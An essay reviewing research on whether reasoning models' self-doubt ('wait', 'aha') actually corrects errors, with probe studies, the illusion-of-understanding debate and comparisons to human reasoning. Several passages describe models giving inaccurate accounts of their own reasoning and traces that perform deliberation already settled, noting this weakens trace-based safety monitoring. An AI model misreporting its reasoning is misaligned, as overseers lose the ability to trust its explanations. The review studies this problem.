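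The models recovered from their own mistakes far less often than from planted ones. Phan and colleagues report a highest rate of 1.9 percent, for the smallest R1 model, but that is a share of all problems, including those with a correct trace. When that model's trace was wrong, it recovered about 11 percent of the time. A planted mistake is often in a problem the model can solve, while its own mistakes tend to come on problems it is weak at.

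### Does "wait" change the answer?

A model's comments on its own answer often have little effect. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what eight reasoning models wrote after first reaching an answer to a mathematics problem. More than 90 percent of these reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2 percent turned a wrong answer into a right one. The reflections took up 17 to 48 percent of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

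Checking can be useful even if it rarely changes an answer, since a check of a right answer should confirm it. If a model first gets 80 of 100 problems right, and checking corrects three of the 20 wrong answers and changes nothing else, the score rises by three points, but 17 mistakes remain.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for traces in which a model changed its approach partway through, often after a phrase such as "Wait, let's re-evaluate". In their main experiments, which used a small Qwen model, traces with a change were right 2.6 percent of the time, compared with 16.4 percent for the rest. That comparison is misleading, because more than four fifths of the changes came from sliding-block puzzles that the model almost never solved either way. In mathematics alone, the figures were 14 and 33 percent, and the gap shrank to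 about 8 points when the researchers compared attempts at the same problem. A change of approach is probably more often a symptom of trouble than a cure for it.

Asking the model to reconsider worked better. When the researchers queried it again and added "Wait, we need to reconsider", its accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2 to 40.6 percent, though some of that gain may come from just having a second attempt.

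What follows the word seems to matter more than the word. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) describes tests in which models received flawed worked solutions, with or without "Wait," at the end. The accuracy with "Wait," fitted the formula

$$A_{\text{wait}}=e\,A_{\text{told}}+(1-e)\,A_{\text{none}},$$

where $e$ is the share of replies in which the model went on to reflect explicitly. $A_{\text{told}}$ is its accuracy when the added text admits a mistake outright, and $A_{\text{none}}$ is its accuracy without explicit reflection when nothing is added. So "Wait," helped when an actual re-examination followed and otherwise made little difference.

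In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested individual reasoning steps by slightly changing the numbers in them and measuring how much the probability of the model's answer moved. They did this with the earlier steps intact and again with them altered too, then averaged the two effect sizes. By this measure, about a third of the steps by Kimi-K2.6, a very large open model, had almost no influence on its answer. In one example, the researchers altered the earlier numbers but left a correct self-check in place, and the model did not use the check and answered wrongly. They could sometimes make a model use such a check by editing its internal activity.

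Their word for these steps, "decorative", may be too strong. The method makes the model answer immediately after the step, so a "wait" that opens a better line of reasoning would score close to zero because its benefit comes later. This may be why different ways of removing reflective phrases have produced different results. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) proposes blocking words such as "Wait" and "Hmm", but von Recum and colleagues found that rewording traces to remove expressions of doubt lowered accuracy.

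### Is the phrase only a habit of style?

If "wait" were purely a habit, it should appear equally often whatever is happening inside the network. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict which of four options DeepSeek-R1 would finally choose. In 215 of 522 traces, the probe was at least 90 percent confident throughout. In one of these, about the term "New World Order", R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, although the probe could predict its final answer from the start.

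Reconsiderations, backtracks and sudden realisations made up 2.0 percent of the steps in these confident traces and 4.5 percent in the others, so the phrases are not purely stylistic. But Boppana and colleagues overstate the pattern when they write that these steps occur "almost exclusively" where confidence shifts. If both groups of traces had the same number of steps, about 31 percent of the reconsiderations, backtracks and realisations would have come from the confident ones.

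The phrases and the shifts in confidence also didn't occur in a consistent order. On one exam, R1's reconsiderations were twice as common after a shift, but on a harder exam they weren't, and for GPT-OSS-120B the phrase tended to come first. Hard questions may produce both more doubt and more phrases expressing it. The probe also can't identify errors, because it measures confidence in an answer that may be wrong. A given "wait" could accompany a real correction, general uncertainty or neither, and the text alone doesn't show which.

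### Doubts that lead nowhere

The clearest recent examples of models doubting a belief without correcting it come from Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *TuringSpace*. They gave models visual puzzles to solve by clicking and dragging on a screen, and examined 293 failed attempts by Kimi K3 and two Qwen3.8 models. Each failure stemmed from one wrong belief, such as a misreading of the picture. The model questioned that belief in 89.4 percent of the attempts but gave it up in 7.5 percent.

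The model worked out the correct solution in 58 attempts but went back to its original belief in 36 of them. In one puzzle, it had to predict where a falling block would land. It calculated the right cell and stated it as its conclusion, but submitted its first choice because it was unsure how far the block would fall.

These rates don't show how often doubt fails to help, because the sample contains no attempts in which doubt led to a solution. They do show that the model usually remarked on a problem in the attempts that failed. In 86 percent of the 36 attempts, the model also reported details that weren't on the screen, compared with 55 percent of the attempts in which it never questioned its belief. Ding and colleagues conclude that the model uses long reasoning to defend a wrong belief. Some of the difference may be due to length, since a longer trace has more room for invented details.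 Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, labelled the attempts, and a researcher who checked 50 of them agreed with 92 percent of its labels.

### Illusion or poor coordination?

Researchers disagree about what to call it when a model explains a rule, breaks it and then identifies its mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues call this an illusion of understanding, and write that no human would give the combination of answers that GPT-4o gave about its failed rhyme. In their view, a good definition shows that a person understands a concept, but not that a model does.

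Queloz and Beckmann think this underestimates the model, because it could state the rule and detect when it was broken. They describe understanding in language models as *polyphonic*, meaning that many mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to each output.

They compare a model to a jury that deliberates in relays. A new panel arrives each morning and has only the notes that earlier panels left. Some jurors have relevant expertise, while others judge witnesses by their manner or count how often a name comes up. Each juror reads some of the notes and adds more. Nobody presides, but the jury has to deliver a single verdict on the last day.

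Each day's panel stands for one layer of the network. The table is the *residual stream*, a long list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to, and the notes are the features in it. A group of jurors who carry out one procedure over several days is a circuit. The verdict is the next token, so a reply takes many verdicts, and the jurors who decide one may not decide the next.

A language model can explain a rule correctly and still fail to follow it. The mechanisms that produce its definition of a rhyme scheme may have little in common with those that choose a rhyming word, and nothing ensures that the word fits the definition. In people, the principles someone cites normally guide what that person does. One of Queloz and Beckmann's examples is Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59, which described a sound method but not the one it had used.

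A model can have several mechanisms for a single task. The philosophers cite work by Chen and colleagues, who searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small set of connections that could do a task on its own. They discouraged each search from reusing connections, and found several sets with little overlap.

A wrong answer may mean that the model has no sound mechanism for the task. But it may have one that fails to reach the output, which can happen in four ways:

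| What goes wrong | In the jury room | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The mechanism is inactive | The expert says nothing | Llama 3 has arithmetic shortcuts that respond only to certain ranges of numbers |
| It is misapplied | The expert works from a garbled account of the case | A model loses its place on an accurate street map |
| It is outvoted | The expert speaks but loses the vote | Unreliable parts of a network outweigh reliable ones when it closes brackets |
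| It runs short of computation | The jury runs out of time | A model fails when it has to answer at once but succeeds with a reasoning trace |

The street map belongs to a small model that Vafa, who also worked on the potemkin study, and colleagues trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan. The model nearly always made legal turns, but some of its routes implied streets that can't exist, and it did much worse when the researchers forced it to take detours. They concluded that the model was very far from recovering the true map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas later found an accurate map in its internal activity, but on long or diverted journeys the signal for the taxi's position was too weak, and noise could put the taxi at the wrong intersection.

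A model can have an accurate mechanism that doesn't control its output. Queloz and Beckmann allow for this by separating the *depth* of understanding, which is how accurate and general a mechanism is, from its *hold*, which is how reliably that mechanism determines what the model does. By their definition, a model understands what it is doing in a given case only if a sound mechanism controls the output. GPT-4o therefore didn't understand what it was doing when it wrote the bad rhyme, and Mancoridis and colleagues largely agree. The two groups disagree about what explains the model's good definition.

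### What would count against this account

If every mistake could be attributed to a hidden but sound mechanism, the theory would explain nothing. Queloz and Beckmann propose checking whether a mechanism is present, whether the relevant cases activate it, whether it controls the output, and how widely these findings hold.

A model may fail on a puzzle because it has a sound mechanism but doesn't use it. Strong evidence against this explanation would be that boosting every candidate mechanism and giving the model more room to reason didn't improve its answers on new examples. That evidence wouldn't be conclusive, since the tools may miss a mechanism. Training could provide another test. A model with a sound but unused mechanism should need only a little training to improve, while a model without one should need much more.

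The claim that explaining and doing rest on separate mechanisms is easier to test. Researchers could suppress the parts of a network that matter most for defining rhyme schemes and see whether its rhymes get worse. If explaining and doing failed together across many concepts, the claim would lose much of its support. To test the illusion reading, researchers could ask a model to explain a rhyme scheme that someone has just invented, which should be difficult if the model has only memorised definitions. Neither test appears to have been published.

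One result points to poor coordination in some cases. Venhoff and colleagues found that a reasoning model's traces consisted of a few kinds of move, such as planning, checking and backtracking, and that the model it was built from already had the internal patterns for them. They trained a simple classifier to choose the next move and steered the original model towards it. This closed most of the gap between the two models, so the original model mainly lacked control over when to make each move.

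### The case against words like "notice"

Sceptics object to the vocabulary. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue that a person says "aha" because of a sudden internal change, but a model has no such state. After it writes "aha", the only difference at the next step is one more token in its input.

That is true of the text, but the network also computes new internal activity at every token, and later steps draw on it. In one of Boppana and colleagues' examples, R1 concluded partway through a trace that a question concerned Python 3, not Python 2, and the probe's reading changed at about the same time. So the claim that there is no internal change is too strong. The sceptics' main point still holds: resemblance to human scratch work doesn't show what a trace's words do. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) therefore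 advises against relying on traces for safety monitoring in critical settings until better evidence links them to internal computations.

Queloz and Beckmann reply that we can't do without cognitive terms altogether. Suppose a doctor has to decide whether to trust a model's diagnosis of an unusual case. Calling the model a pattern matcher doesn't help, because good and bad diagnoses both come from matching patterns. The doctor needs to know whether these patterns reflect the causes of the disease or only how people write about it. That distinction serves the same purpose as the one between understanding and parroting. A sceptic could accept all this and still avoid the word "understanding", so part of the dispute is about labels.

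### Mistakes despite competence

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, distinguish *performance*, how closely behaviour meets a standard, from *competence*, the capacity to meet it under ideal conditions. A student who knows the material can still fail an exam because of nerves. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers are quick to suspect a model's successes but seldom ask whether something incidental caused its failures.

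In one study, people handled deeply nested sentences better than language models did, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Lampinen added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. The required answer format can also hide an ability. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that a model may be unable to answer a false-belief test in the expected form and still give the right completion a higher probability. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns against the double standard of counting slips against models' competence but not people's.

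This defence needs a limit, because if every obstacle counted as incidental, no failure could show a lack of competence. For Millière and Rathkopf, whether an obstacle is incidental depends on whether the failure comes from the parts of the system that normally produce its successes. GPT-4o correctly judged that the two words in its bad rhyme don't rhyme, so the mistake can't be fully explained by a lack of information about how words sound, even if training on written tokens provides little of it.

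### Do people do the same?

Older psychology experiments bear on Mancoridis and colleagues' claim that no human would answer like GPT-4o.

De Neys and Glumicic (2008), in *Conflict Monitoring in Dual Process Theories of Thinking*, gave people problems in which a description suggested one answer and the numbers another. In a typical problem, a group contains 995 lawyers and 5 engineers, and one randomly chosen member is described in a way that fits an engineer. Most people answer "engineer", although "lawyer" is far more likely. Participants who thought aloud rarely mentioned the numbers. Yet they took longer than on problems without a conflict, and later remembered the numbers better. They seem to have registered the conflict and still given the intuitive answer.

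*Bats, Balls, and Substitution Sensitivity* (De Neys, Rossi and Houdé, 2013) reports a similar sign in people's confidence. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. People who gave the wrong answer were less confident in it than in their answer to a version with no tempting wrong answer. Their doubt may partly reflect the trickier wording, just as a model's doubt may reflect how hard a question looks.

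In these experiments, people seem to have an error signal but say nothing. GPT-4o's remark about its rhyme is different because it came only when someone asked about the two words.

People's explanations are unreliable in other ways. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to explain how the devices work. People lowered their ratings after trying. They discovered the gap in their understanding by trying to explain, whereas the models in the potemkin study explained concepts well but failed at using them.

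Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, had shoppers choose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers tended to pick the one on the far right. None of them gave its position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly all denied that it had influenced them. Claude makes a similar mistake when it explains how it added numbers by describing a plausible method instead of the one it used.

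The claim that no human shows this pattern is too broad. People sometimes sense a conflict and answer despite it, give false accounts of their reasons, or keep typing an old password when they know it has changed. It may still be true that people who can define a rhyme scheme and hear that two words don't rhyme will seldom use those words as the rhyme when they have time to think. Testing this narrower claim would require the human baseline that the potemkin study lacks.

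### Is it weakness of will?

Philosophers traditionally use *weakness of will* to mean judging one course better but freely and intentionally taking another, like a smoker who lights a cigarette after deciding it would be better not to. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates argues that this is impossible, because nobody willingly does what they believe to be worse. Davidson (1970) replied in *How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?* that someone can judge one action better in light of all their reasons and still act on a weaker reason.

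Claude Opus 4.6's repeated answer of 48 resembles this in one respect. Not knowing the right answer can't explain the error, because the model had derived 24 and written that 48 was wrong.

But the smoker acts for a reason, such as pleasure, and Opus 4.6 had no comparable reason to answer 48 unless we count a trained tendency as a desire. We also call the smoker weak because we assume he could have refrained. Opus 4.6 kept trying to correct itself and failing, which is closer to a compulsion or to the old password. Weakness of will also requires one agent who both judges and acts. In Queloz and Beckmann's jury room, the notes in favour of 24 and the verdict of 48 may come from different jurors, and it is unclear which juror's view counts as the model's.

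Many of the milder cases are even less like weakness of will. The model that calculated where the block would land and then submitted its first choice had come to doubt its calculation. Abandoning a conclusion out of doubt isn't weakness of will, even when the conclusion was right.
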